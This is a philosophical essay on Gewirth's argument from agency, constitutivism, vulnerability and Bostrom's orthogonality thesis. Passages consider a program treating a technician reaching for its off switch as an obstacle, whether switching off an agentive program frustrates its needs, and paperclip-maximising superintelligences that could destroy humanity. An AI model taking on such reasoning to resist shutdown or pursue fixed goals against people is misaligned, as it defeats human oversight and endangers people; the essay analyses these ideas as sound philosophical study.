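Instead, Silverstein follows Velleman in separating two questions. One is an agent's question about whether to go on being an agent. People ask it when they consider taking a nap, going under general anaesthetic or throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Suppose all action aimed at pleasure, and agents therefore ought to do whatever would bring them the most pleasure. Pursuing pleasure too deliberately tends to spoil it, so they might sometimes get more of it by not being agents for a while.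 They would still be using the standard of pleasure to decide this, so the decision wouldn't undermine the standard.

Ferrero worries more about whether agents can justify being agents. If a woman discovered that she had no reason to be an agent, she ought to stop immediately, but any step she took to stop would be another action. Silverstein thinks she needs no such justification, because norms apply to her if she is an agent, whether or not being one is good. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, also argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a man may have had no good reason to become a father, but he still owes his children support.

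The other question is whether to become an agent, asked by something that isn't one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense. He compares becoming an agent to waking up, which he does every morning but not for a reason, because he can't do anything for a reason until he is awake. Enoch might say that shmagents have their own reasons, for "shmactions". Silverstein replies that he could just as well invent "ractions" for rocks, and nobody would wonder which ractions a rock ought to perform. He also doubts that a being without the defining features of agency could be much like an agent. He compares it to "shmess", a game that is just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules.

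Leffler disagrees, and thinks that a sufficiently sophisticated shmagent could have reasons for what it does without being an agent. This is plausible if a theory's account of agency is demanding. A man who takes an umbrella because it is raining seems to have a reason to take it, whether or not he is trying to constitute himself. Silverstein can fairly point out that Enoch promised not to dispute anyone's account of action. But then constitutivists have to defend those accounts, and show that a being without the feature they consider essential to agency has no reasons.

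The burglar is an agent, so he is asking the first kind of question, whether he should, as an agent, do what agency requires. Silverstein's answer depends on a theory that to be a reason for action is to bear in the right way on the aim that all action has. If that is true, a constitutivist can say, as the realist did, that it makes no sense to ask for a further reason. The burglar could reject the theory without contradicting himself, but that wouldn't make it false, just as water was H₂O even when people could deny it without contradicting themselves.

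Silverstein sets out this theory without trying to prove it, and he admits that it may have gaps. If Silverstein is right, Enoch has shown that constitutivists need to explain what a reason is as well as what an agent is, but he hasn't refuted constitutivism.

### Not caring about an "ought"

In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld replies that Enoch has misunderstood Gewirth and Kant. On Beyleveld's reading, they argue that an agent must accept the moral law in order to understand herself as an agent, not that norms follow from what makes someone an agent. If she rejects the law, she is still an agent, though a confused one, so a burglar doesn't escape it by calling himself a shmagent.

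If Beyleveld's agent Agnes is indifferent to what agency requires of her, he says, it "merely means that she does not care that she categorically ought" to comply. On his view, she is still bound by the requirement, just as someone who doesn't care about his debts still owes the money. He adds that it must be possible for her not to care, since otherwise it would make no sense to tell her that she ought to comply.

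This is a good reply to someone who argues "I don't care, so it doesn't apply to me". But Enoch can ask why a requirement of self-understanding should determine what anyone ought to *do*. Most people misunderstand themselves in some way, for example by overrating their driving, and it isn't obvious that they all ought to act differently as a result.

Beyleveld starts from the claim that a being with reason and understanding can't avoid the question of what she may or ought to do. Agnes asks this question because she is an agent. She therefore can't accept an answer that implies she isn't an agent, according to Beyleveld's rule in *Williams' False Dilemma*.

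This seems persuasive for anyone who sincerely asks the question, if the derivation is valid. But the burglar may not ask it. He may wonder only how to open the safe. Beyleveld would say that he still ought to go home, whether or not the question interests him, but that reply won't make him leave.

### Must we believe it, or is it true?

Stroud's objection to transcendental arguments concerns truth rather than motivation. Schüz (2023) explains that when someone argues that experience or thought is possible only if something is true, Stroud substitutes the claim that it is possible only if we *believe* that thing is true. In Gewirth's case, this replaces "agents have rights" with "every agent must believe that agents have rights".

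An example from the English philosopher G. E. Moore shows why the difference matters. I can't sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although this is true whenever it rains without my realizing it. So a claim that nobody can coherently make about herself may still be true. In the same way, agents may have no rights even if no agent can coherently deny that agents have them.

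Schüz disputes the widespread view that the objection defeats in advance every transcendental argument about the world. Gewirth doesn't need to dispute it, because he claims only to show what an agent must accept, and he thinks this is enough to settle what she ought to do. Ferrero points out that even a modest conclusion of this kind is fairly strong. Stroud himself later held that some beliefs are invulnerable, in the sense that nobody could consistently conclude both that we all hold them and that they are false.

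The burglar therefore can't use Stroud's objection as an excuse. He may suspect, while reading philosophy, that rights are a fiction every agent has to believe in. But when he stands under the window he has to decide as an agent, and as an agent he can't coherently think that the woman upstairs has no rights. Moore's example is different because a man who is unsure about the rain can look outside, whereas the burglar can only decide as an agent. This answer should satisfy someone who wants to know what to do, but it doesn't fully answer someone who wants to know whether there really are rights.

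Beyleveld accepts this limit. He says in *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* that Agnes can be certain only of what she must believe to understand herself, and so can't be certain that anything exists outside her experience. He argues that this doubt doesn't excuse her from considering other people, because if other agents exist, her actions can harm them. As a precaution, she must treat whatever appears to be an agent as one. He adds that this doesn't require her to act as though God exists, because nothing she does could affect God's existence.

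### Choosing to be inconsistent

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), imagined telling an immoral man that he accepts something that commits him to behaving morally. The man has to give up his immoral behaviour, what he accepts, or his consistency on this point. He gives up his consistency, and if we call him irrational, he can accept the label.

Contradicting himself would probably do the immoral man little harm. If Kant's embezzling steward believed both that the auditor was coming in June and that the auditor wasn't, his plans would soon go wrong. But claiming rights for himself while denying them to others needn't interfere with his embezzling. Most people have some inconsistent beliefs and manage well enough.

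An accusation of inconsistency also usually shows only that a person must change something, not what he must change. If you tell a man who eats pork that he can't consistently object to eating dogs, he may decide that eating dogs is fine. A valid argument from agency would be stronger, because the burglar couldn't become consistent by giving up its premises. As long as he acts, he judges that his purpose is worth pursuing and, by hypothesis, is committed to everything that follows from that judgment. He could become consistent only by accepting the woman's rights or by ceasing to be an agent.

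Such an argument would also leave him without any justification. He couldn't tell the woman, the police or himself that he was entitled to the jewellery without contradicting something he has to accept. He could say only that he had no interest in being justified.

According to Leffler, Enoch thinks the sceptic is "the embodiment of a problem we face, because of our commitments," and that it is a mistake to treat him as a real person we have to convince. Enoch was criticising people who answer the shmagent by catching him out for asking his question. But his point also makes Nozick's immoral man less of a worry. A woman who has always tried to treat people decently may wonder whether she is a dupe and a burglar sees things more clearly. A valid argument would show her that he doesn't, even if it didn't persuade him.

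The philosopher E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into a logical error. A murderer's main fault doesn't seem to be that his beliefs conflict. If Gewirth's argument were valid, even the sadistic Caligula would be inconsistent, but his victims would object much more to his cruelty. It is also hard to see how logic could explain why some wrongs are worse than others, since a man who steals a pencil contradicts himself just as surely as a man who kills.

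A defender of Gewirth can reply that what proves an act wrong may differ from what makes it wrong. Fingerprints can prove that a man committed murder, but his crime is the killing. In the same way, the contradiction proves that the murderer must accept his victim's right to life, but he does wrong by violating that right. Murder is worse than stealing a pencil because the victim loses far more, as Gewirth's ranking of the goods agents need already implies.

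This seems a good answer about acts, but Bond's complaint still has some force about motives. Suppose the burglar accepts the argument and then leaves only because he can't bear to contradict himself. He has done what Gewirth's principle requires, but he did it for the sake of his own consistency, and he may care no more about the woman upstairs than he did when he came in.

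## Do these arguments presuppose an agent that can be harmed?

The burglar could lose the freedom and well-being he needs if a neighbour injured him, the police locked him up, or an accomplice lied to him about the alarm. In Gewirth's argument, he demands that others not take these goods from him, and everything he must later grant the woman upstairs follows from that demand. An agent that nobody could injure, imprison or deceive would have no obvious reason to make that demand. So the argument may hold only for agents who can be harmed, although Gewirth meant it to hold for all agents.

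### Four meanings of vulnerability

People are vulnerable in many ways. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, a collection of essays, mention illness, grief, humiliation and political violence, among others. For an argument from agency, four meanings of the word matter:

- Something can damage the agent's ability to act.
- Other agents can damage it.
- The agent minds losing it.
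- The agent has a body that suffers.

These don't always go together. A castaway can go blind even if nobody else is on her island to blind her. A soldier who has volunteered for a suicide mission may not mind dying. A surgeon could kill an anaesthetised patient without causing any suffering.

Gewirth's argument doesn't require agents to have bodies that can suffer. Bielby says that agents could be androids, and he calls them "entities" because "beings" might suggest that they have to be alive. Beyleveld, in *The Duties We Have to Future Generations*, thinks the argument should use only the abstract idea of a condition that agents need, and leave the list of particular needs for later. Pain matters to the argument mainly because it interferes with action. Torture, for example, is a serious violation because nobody can plan or choose properly while being tortured.

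Gewirth's argument does presuppose an agent who minds failing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it relies on the claim that all agents want their actions to succeed. But an agent needn't want to survive, as Beyleveld concedes. Bielby applies the argument even to someone who is trying to end her own agency. A woman who plans to kill herself still needs enough freedom and mental balance to carry out her plan.

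The possibility of damage becomes relevant at the first stage, where the agent accepts that she ought to defend what she needs. Beyleveld assumes that agency has generic conditions, whose loss would make any agent less able to act or to succeed. But "I ought to defend them" requires her to act only if she could lose them. A triangle needs three sides, for example, but it has no need to protect them because it can't lose one and still be a triangle.

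The second stage involves other agents because a right is a claim on them. Their actions must affect whether the agent keeps her freedom and well-being. They need not be able to hurt her, since Beyleveld's version includes rights to help. If only falling rocks could injure her, she would have no use for a right not to be attacked, but she could still claim a right to be rescued.

### No right to what nobody can take away

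Fuenmayor and Benzmüller made vulnerability an explicit assumption in their computer version of the argument, through the axiom that everyone could lack freedom and well-being. According to the comments in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the program could make all the earlier assumptions true with only one possible world. Once they added the axioms that people can have these goods and can lack them, it needed at least two, because the same person has to have freedom and well-being in one world and lack them in another.

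The definitions themselves also limit who can have a right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use an "ideal" obligation, which they define roughly as follows, where P(w) is the set of worlds that are possible from world w:

*A ought to be the case at w if and only if (i) A is what ought to hold given P(w), and (ii) A is false in at least one world in P(w).*

Having a right, in their theory, means that it ought to be the case that nobody interferes. Now suppose that nobody could possibly interfere with the freedom and well-being of an agent called Vera:

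1. Vera has a right to her freedom and well-being only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them.
2. By clause (ii), this ought to be the case only if somebody does interfere with them in some possible world.
3. There is no such world, so Vera doesn't have the right.

This result follows from the definitions alone, whatever one thinks of Gewirth's premises.

The contingency axiom states only that Albert could lack freedom and well-being, not that anyone could take them away. The second claim depends on another axiom, that what ought to be the case ought to be possible. If Albert ought to have freedom and well-being, it ought to be possible for him to have them. By clause (ii), there is then a possible world in which it isn't possible for him to have them, and by the interference axiom, somebody in that world is interfering. So the theory implies that every agent is open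 to interference, although no single axiom states this.

In the simplest deontic logic, whatever is true in every possible world ought to be the case, so Vera would instead have a right that nobody could violate. Clause (ii) is closer to how people ordinarily think about obligations, since they rarely forbid what nobody can do. But the choice of logic matters little in practice, because such a right would never require anyone to behave differently.

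### Four agents

The argument can be tried on four agents who differ in the ways they are vulnerable.

| Agent | Can something damage its ability to act? | Can others damage it? | Does it mind? | Does it have a body that suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human being | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A program that people can switch off or deceive | Yes | Yes | At least when this defeats its purposes | No |
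| Vera, whom nothing and nobody can impair | No | No | She has no loss to mind | Perhaps |
| An agent indifferent to its own continuation | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Human beings are vulnerable in all four ways, though some are more vulnerable than others. Bielby applies Gewirth's principle to medical research on people who may have trouble understanding what they are agreeing to. Because the principle gives agents a right to be helped, he argues, researchers must not only obtain a signature but also explain the aims of the research, what taking part involves and why they have approached this person. A participant whose ability to decide is in doubt should get more specialised help, ideally from someone with no direct interest in the research going ahead. The participant's vulnerability affects how much others must do, but the right to be helped comes from being an agent.

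Suppose a program chooses its own purposes, and so counts as an agent. Switching it off stops it from acting, at least until someone restarts it. Feeding it false information also damages its agency, because being deceived is a loss of freedom in Gewirth's sense. A program might need less protection than a person in some respects. For example, it may lose only time if someone can restart it exactly where it stopped. But it still has needs that others can frustrate, so Gewirth's argument should apply to it if it applies to us. Williams's objection would apply too, because the program could treat a technician reaching for the switch as an obstacle without having to think that she was about to wrong it.

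Very few agents could be like Vera. Other people might beat her at chess, but nothing they did would make her less able to think, choose and act. A tyrant with a loyal army still needs food and accurate information. Even Zeus isn't like Vera, because in the *Iliad* Hera deceives him and has him put to sleep while Poseidon helps the Greeks.

Gewirth's indirect proof fails for Vera. She can accept that it is permissible for other people to take away her freedom and well-being without contradicting her judgement that she must have them, because she will have them whatever anyone does.

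A defender of Gewirth might reply that Vera would have to claim the right if she were weaker. Smith uses a similar argument against powerful agents. But Gewirth's method allows only judgements that an agent can't avoid making when she acts, and Vera can act without considering what she would demand if she were weaker.

One could also reply that there couldn't be an agent like Vera. Paphitis (2014), in *Control and Vulnerability*, argues that vulnerability is part of what makes us human agents, since our agency emerges only where something threatens it. But she also says that vulnerability distinguishes our agency from that of supernatural, disembodied or immortal beings, so her claim is about human agency and doesn't rule Vera out.

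The mere possibility of Vera also weakens the argument from the sufficiency of agency. The burglar couldn't base his right on his blue eyes, because he would still have to claim it if they were brown. But he wouldn't have to claim it if, like Vera, he couldn't be harmed. So he can base his right on being an agent *who can be harmed* without contradicting himself. The woman upstairs would still have the same right, because she can be harmed too. But even if the argument is otherwise sound, it only commits vulnerable agents to respecting one another and leaves out Vera, who might well be the most dangerous agent.

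Beyleveld could appeal to his premise that whatever an agent must accept simply as an agent binds every other agent. But Brenda has to defend herself because she is an agent who can be harmed, so her commitment doesn't follow simply from her being an agent.

In the computer version, by contrast, if we exempt Vera from the contingency axiom, the program can still prove from her standpoint that Brenda has a right, because that part of the proof uses only facts about Brenda. Vera would then have duties and no rights. But the proof depends on the theory's assumption that whatever is necessarily good for Brenda ought to be the case, and Vera has even less reason than Albert to accept that.

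The last agent pursues its purposes but doesn't care whether it continues to exist. If it cares only about finishing its present task, it is like the woman who plans to die on Friday, and Gewirth's argument applies to it until the task is done. An agent that wouldn't mind being stopped halfway is a harder case. In Beyleveld's version, its duty to defend itself lapses because it is willing to suffer general damage to its ability to act. Nobody wrongs it by stopping it, since other people's duties to it depend on its will. It may still have a duty to others to survive, as Beyleveld says a father may have to stay alive for the sake of the family he supports.

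In this version, the indifferent agent still has duties to others. It must accept that other people ought not to damage its agency *against its will*, and it must grant them the same protection, even if it never objects to anything itself. Similarly, a man who lets anyone walk across his garden still owns it, and his generosity doesn't entitle him to walk across his neighbour's. Gewirth's own wording suits this agent less well, because his agent says "I must have freedom and well-being", and an agent that would happily abandon any purpose has no need to insist on that.

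### Hume's powerless creatures

Vera raises a problem about the agent who is supposed to have duties, while David Hume considered a case in which the unusual party is the one to whom duties would be owed. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or, however badly we provoked them, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us and they could have no rights or property.

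His reason is that justice exists because it is useful. People of roughly equal strength benefit from leaving one another's possessions alone, but we would gain nothing from such an arrangement with creatures who can't threaten us. He says this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' great superiority tempted them to see American Indians in the same way, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

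A follower of Gewirth can answer that rights rest on agency, not power. Hume's creatures are rational and presumably have purposes. If a human must claim a right because she is an agent, she must grant it to them too, whether or not they can retaliate. The possibility of Vera doesn't undermine this answer, because the humans in Hume's story are still vulnerable to one another and so still have rights to claim, and the creatures share the agency on which those claims rest.

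Hume could reply that the humans demand restraint from one another only because each can offer it in return. They needn't think that needing something gives anyone a right to it. This reply brings back the dispute about Gewirth's second stage, so Gewirth's answer to Hume is no stronger than his argument for that stage. Gewirth's conclusion is still much easier to accept than Hume's. Hume's creatures depend entirely on their masters' kindness, and his example of the Europeans shows how little protection that may give. But Hume probably better explains why powerful people have so often conceded rights only to those who could hurt them.

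If all the humans were as invulnerable as Vera, however, Gewirth's argument would protect the creatures no more than Hume's account does. The argument works only if someone could harm the person it addresses, though that someone need not be the victim.

### Kant's holy will

Kant's moral law applies even to God, whose holy will needs no command because nothing tempts it. This holiness has nothing to do with being safe from injury. Vera can't be injured, but she could be spiteful, and if she were, Kant's law would command her as it commands us. So if Kant's argument worked, it would bind an agent to whom Gewirth's argument doesn't apply.

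In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld rejects the idea of a holy will. He argues that the moral law can exist only as a command, because being an agent means combining the power to choose with the desires of a particular individual. This argument may rule out a holy will, but it doesn't rule out Vera, who has desires like anyone else.

For Kant, vulnerability still helps to determine what the law requires. In a collection edited by Mackenzie and colleagues, Paul Formosa quotes Kant's remark that if we could slip out of one body and into another, "like a country", we could do what we liked with our bodies. Creatures who could do this would have no duty to avoid injuring themselves or selling their organs, but we do, because damage to our bodies can destroy our ability to reason. Beyleveld finds a difficulty here for Kant, who thinks morality requires us to believe we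 are immortal, because it makes no sense to forbid immortal agents to destroy themselves.

Formosa also says that we can fail to treat someone as an end by expressing disrespect for her, as well as by damaging her. If so, a Kantian could say that a man who tries to cheat Vera wrongs her even though he can't succeed. The definitions in the computer version rule this out, because they make a right depend on whether interference could succeed.

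### Do the other arguments need less?

Nagel's 1970 argument, if sound, would apply to Vera. It begins with an agent who has reasons of her own, and Vera has some, even if only to win at chess. It then requires her to see herself as one person among others. The others must have interests that she can affect, but she doesn't have to be at risk herself. Nagel's appeal to resentment fits her less well, because "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" has little force against a person to whom nobody could do it. His later argument about pain does require someone who suffers, but this need not be the agent deciding whether to help.

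Korsgaard's agent has to value her own humanity, but she can do that without fearing for it. Vera could step back from a desire and ask whether it gave her a reason, as the psychiatrist did at the dinner party. Korsgaard thinks an agent can lose an identity she values, but in her main examples the agent loses it by acting against it. If reasons are public, other people must also be able to give Vera reasons, as they do when they call her name, but for this she only has to hear and understand them.

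In discourse ethics, the rules against coercing and excluding people have a use as long as at least one participant can be coerced or excluded. If Vera, who cannot be harmed, threatened Brenda while trying to convince her that a rule was right, she would contradict what she presupposes by arguing. Vera can avoid the contradiction by not arguing, and she has less need to argue than most people. Habermas warned that anyone who gave up trying to reach an understanding with others would go mad or kill himself, but neither could happen to Vera.

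These arguments therefore apply to more agents than Gewirth's does, but their premises are easier to reject. An amoralist can deny that her reasons must be reasons for everyone, or decline to argue. If she is human, she can hardly deny Gewirth's premise that she needs to be alive and free from interference to get what she wants.

### MacIntyre and the rationalists

Alasdair MacIntyre thinks that Western moral philosophers have paid too little attention to vulnerability. Shrader-Frechette's *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) quotes his remark in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that "it is most often to others that we owe our survival". Nobody begins life as an agent who chooses her own purposes. We learn to reason about what to do because other people feed, protect and teach us for years, and injury or old age may make us dependent again. MacIntyre argues that we in turn owe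 care to those who need it, often people who have never done anything for us. He also counts the ability to accept help gracefully as a virtue.

Neal (2013), in *Not Gods But Animals*, gives vulnerability an even more central place, arguing that to recognise human dignity is to value people because of their universal vulnerability, not in spite of it. Rationalists such as Gewirth and Kant would answer that many duties arise only if people are vulnerable, but that vulnerability isn't why anyone matters. Albert would not need a duty not to poison Brenda if nothing could poison her, but he has the duty because she is an agent.

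The rationalist answer has considerable merit. Formosa points out that some vulnerabilities aren't worth removing. You could protect yourself completely from disloyal friends by having no friends, and a game you couldn't lose would be dull. Mackenzie and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Butler, who says that people may respond to vulnerability with violence and contempt as well as with care. A swindler looks for lonely pensioners because they are vulnerable, so noticing their vulnerability doesn't by itself give him a reason to protect them.

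But MacIntyre could say the same about agency. The swindler knows that the pensioners make choices, and he relies on this when he persuades them to sign. The original difficulty with Gewirth's argument therefore remains, because recognising that someone is an agent gives the swindler no more reason to spare her than recognising that she is weak does.

Small children are also a problem for the rationalists. Beyleveld says that Gewirth's principle gives its rights only to agents. A newborn doesn't yet choose purposes, so a follower of Gewirth has to protect it less directly. Formosa assumes that Kant's principle covers all human beings, but leaves aside how it covers those who lack rational capacities. MacIntyre avoids this problem because he starts from the care of children. Someone who picks up a crying baby is surely responding to its need, not to any capacity for choice.

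The rationalists have the better explanation for competent adults. Suppose a sick woman understands her illness and refuses treatment. She is vulnerable, and a doctor could protect her by treating her against her will, but this would be wrong because the decision is hers. Mackenzie and colleagues themselves warn that people can use talk of vulnerability and protection to justify unwarranted coercion.

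Shrader-Frechette doubts MacIntyre can protect vulnerable people without appealing to human rights, which he compares to witches and unicorns. Her example is the Taliban's decision in August 2000 to close bakeries in Kabul that employed widows. One widow told the officials to poison her and her five children so that they would die quickly instead of starving. The officials could see how vulnerable she was, but they were enforcing what they took to be Islamic law. Shrader-Frechette thinks MacIntyre, whose norms depend on traditions, has nothing strong enough and widely enough accepted to replace rights.

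MacIntyre could answer that he can condemn such treatment on theological grounds, as he does slavery, and that the officials wouldn't have listened to an appeal to human rights either. That may be so, but a right would at least give the widow a claim that didn't depend on sharing his theology. Shrader-Frechette thinks MacIntyre may need to add something like human rights to his theory, not replace it with a theory of rights. This seems reasonable, since his account of dependence doesn't require him to reject human rights.

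An amoralist could accept everything MacIntyre says about childhood. The burglar may agree that he would have died without his mother's care and still deny that he owes anything to the woman upstairs. MacIntyre would probably think the burglar's upbringing had failed, but he never tried to show that the burglar contradicts himself.

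## Does the orthogonality thesis contradict these arguments?

If Gewirth is right, every agent is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others, whatever it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent could be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. He was writing about artificial intelligence, but his orthogonality thesis covers every possible agent. The two views conflict only if an agent that is rationally committed to something will necessarily act on it.

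### Bostrom's thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human (a "superintelligence") might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. In the standard example, it cares only about making paperclips and turns the whole world, including people, into them.

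Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on it because the man could still be a brilliant planner.

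The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, objects that people who worry about AI tend to slide from claiming that unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that it is likely. Bostrom makes the separate claim that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

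Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, an agent could learn every moral truth and keep its goals. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire might outweigh them. An agent might be very intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or a machine might search for effective plans without having anything like beliefs or desires.

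### Armstrong's arguments

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine setting it the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who denies that such a machine is possible for some goal has to say that a human society would also fail to build an efficient one, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years.

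Armstrong then argues that if humans can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can probably give it any goal that some person has had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. They could widen the range of goals by copying the relationship between a gunman and his victim. A person with a gun to her head will use all her ingenuity to do what the gunman wants, however pointless it is. A designer could put both roles into one machine, with one part checking progress towards the goal and threatening the other if progress is too slow.

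Armstrong's best argument about superintelligent machines concerns an "oracle", a machine that accurately predicts the consequences of possible actions. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a simpler machine that used its answers to find the action that would produce the most paperclips, and then took that action. Together, the two machines would make paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain why nobody could use superhuman predictions for a bad or silly purpose. Gewirth has no reason to reject it, since he never doubted that people can use knowledge for bad ends.

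Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He says their designers would try to prevent unwanted changes to the machines' goals, and that for the view to be true, every designer would have to fail, even if they saw the change coming.

### Being committed and acting on it

Armstrong lists Gewirth among his opponents and describes Gewirth's principle as one that "causes" agents to respect each other's rights. But Gewirth claims that an agent must accept the principle or contradict itself. People who violate others' rights would refute the causal claim, but they don't refute Gewirth's. Kornai and colleagues say that if the argument works, the principle is binding on humans and machines alike, but agents can still violate a principle that is binding on them.

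If Gewirth's argument is sound and the paperclip machine is an agent, the machine might still never work out what it is committed to. Or it might work this out and not be moved, or be moved but want paperclips more. In each case the machine would be contradicting itself, as Gewirth says, but it could still have any level of intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Even a very intelligent machine might keep a contradiction in its own views, because, as Bostrom points out, some kinds of inconsistency do little harm. If a gambler's probability estimates don't fit together, a clever bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that each look good to her but together guarantee a loss. If she never meets such a bookmaker, she may have no good reason to make the effort of correcting her estimates. The paperclip machine, like Nozick's immoral man, could live with its contradiction, and becoming consistent would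 mean giving up a great many paperclips.

The machine might not be an agent in Gewirth's sense. If it has nothing like beliefs or desires, it doesn't judge that its purpose is worth pursuing, so Gewirth's argument, which starts from that judgment, doesn't apply to it. Bostrom's thesis still does. Telling the machine that it isn't really acting would make no difference, as with Enoch's shmagent.

Michael Smith's argument comes closer to contradicting Bostrom, because the skills that define his ideal agent are close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. If Smith is right that every ideal agent wants to help others, an agent at the top of Bostrom's scale of intelligence might be unable to have some goals. But a machine could fall short of Smith's ideal and still be much more intelligent than any human, so his argument still allows most combinations of intelligence and goals.

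### What would refute the thesis?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a combination of three claims that would defeat the usual reasoning about paperclip machines:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

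Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out. A sound argument from agency could replace the first two claims, because an agent could discover its commitments by examining its own judgements, without needing access to independent moral facts. The argument wouldn't establish the third claim, which is also stronger than it may look, because an agent moved by a moral truth may be moved more strongly by something else.

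Even if all three claims were true, we might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be to maximise pleasure. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace us with something that produces it more efficiently. If Gewirth's principle were the true morality, it would forbid this, because replacing us would mean killing agents against their will.

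Several recent writers hope that something like the Tall Order is true. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral realism is correct, any rational agent might recognise moral requirements as binding, whatever it is made of. But the paper also observes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that a machine might recognise them and break them too. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, defines intelligence to include the ability to tell what is valuable. The paperclip machine then doesn't count as intelligent, but changing the definition doesn't make it any less dangerous.

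*The domain of orthogonality*, another forum post, has a more interesting argument. It accepts that a machine might be unable to understand moral truths, but argues that this would limit the goals it could achieve. To turn people into paperclips, for example, the machine would have to predict how they would try to stop it. The post claims that what people do depends partly on moral truths, so the machine would have to learn these truths. If knowing a moral truth is enough to motivate an agent, the machine would then stop harming people. The post admits that a powerful enough machine might not need to predict anyone, and that merely implicit knowledge of morality might not motivate it. I would also object that the machine may only need to know what people *believe* is right, just as an atheist can predict when a congregation will kneel without sharing its faith.

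*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis for a different reason. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perhaps minds that evolve or learn do tend to acquire the two together, which would make some points on Bostrom's graph unlikely but not impossible. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, argues that any agent with a goal has to rank some things above others, but concedes that the final goal can still be arbitrary. Ranking alone isn't moral thinking either, since a burglar can rank jewellery above cutlery.

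### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept Bostrom's thesis as he means it, but deny that it helps to show that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the usual argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers virtually everything humans can do, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

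Using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't help, in their view. Humans can reflect on their goals, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to as well. A person whose parents had raised her to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. But a purely instrumental intelligence might be as harmless as a chess program, which plays superbly but calculates only moves on the board.

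A game-playing program would have to think beyond its game to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that realises it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. If it can think of that, they ask, why couldn't it also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go?

Kant, as Kleingeld reads him, similarly suggests that an agent who questions one of her ends will eventually question them all. Häggström's answer is roughly the Humean's. The program can consider whether other things matter more than winning at Go, but winning at Go is its only standard for deciding, so it will conclude that they don't. Greater intelligence would help it reject the idea that they do, just as it would help it reject a plainly false factual claim.

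Häggström allows that a machine might change its final goal in unusual circumstances. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopts protecting ecosystems as its final goal. If the paperclip machine agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip machine would agree because that would leave more paperclips in existence.

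One objection is that the machine might see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström once answered that paperclips then couldn't have been its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes, contrary to the Tall Order, that a machine can have a final goal that reasoning won't change.

Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but they don't show that it would have to change them. The ambiguity they allege also seems avoidable, because a machine could be instrumentally intelligent across a very wide range of tasks, and this is enough for both premises. Armstrong's combination of an oracle and a simple paperclip machine would be such a machine.

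### Dung's defence

Müller and Cannon consider rescuing the argument by supposing that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, but say this claim would need a defense. Dung defends it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, which answers two objections to Bostrom.

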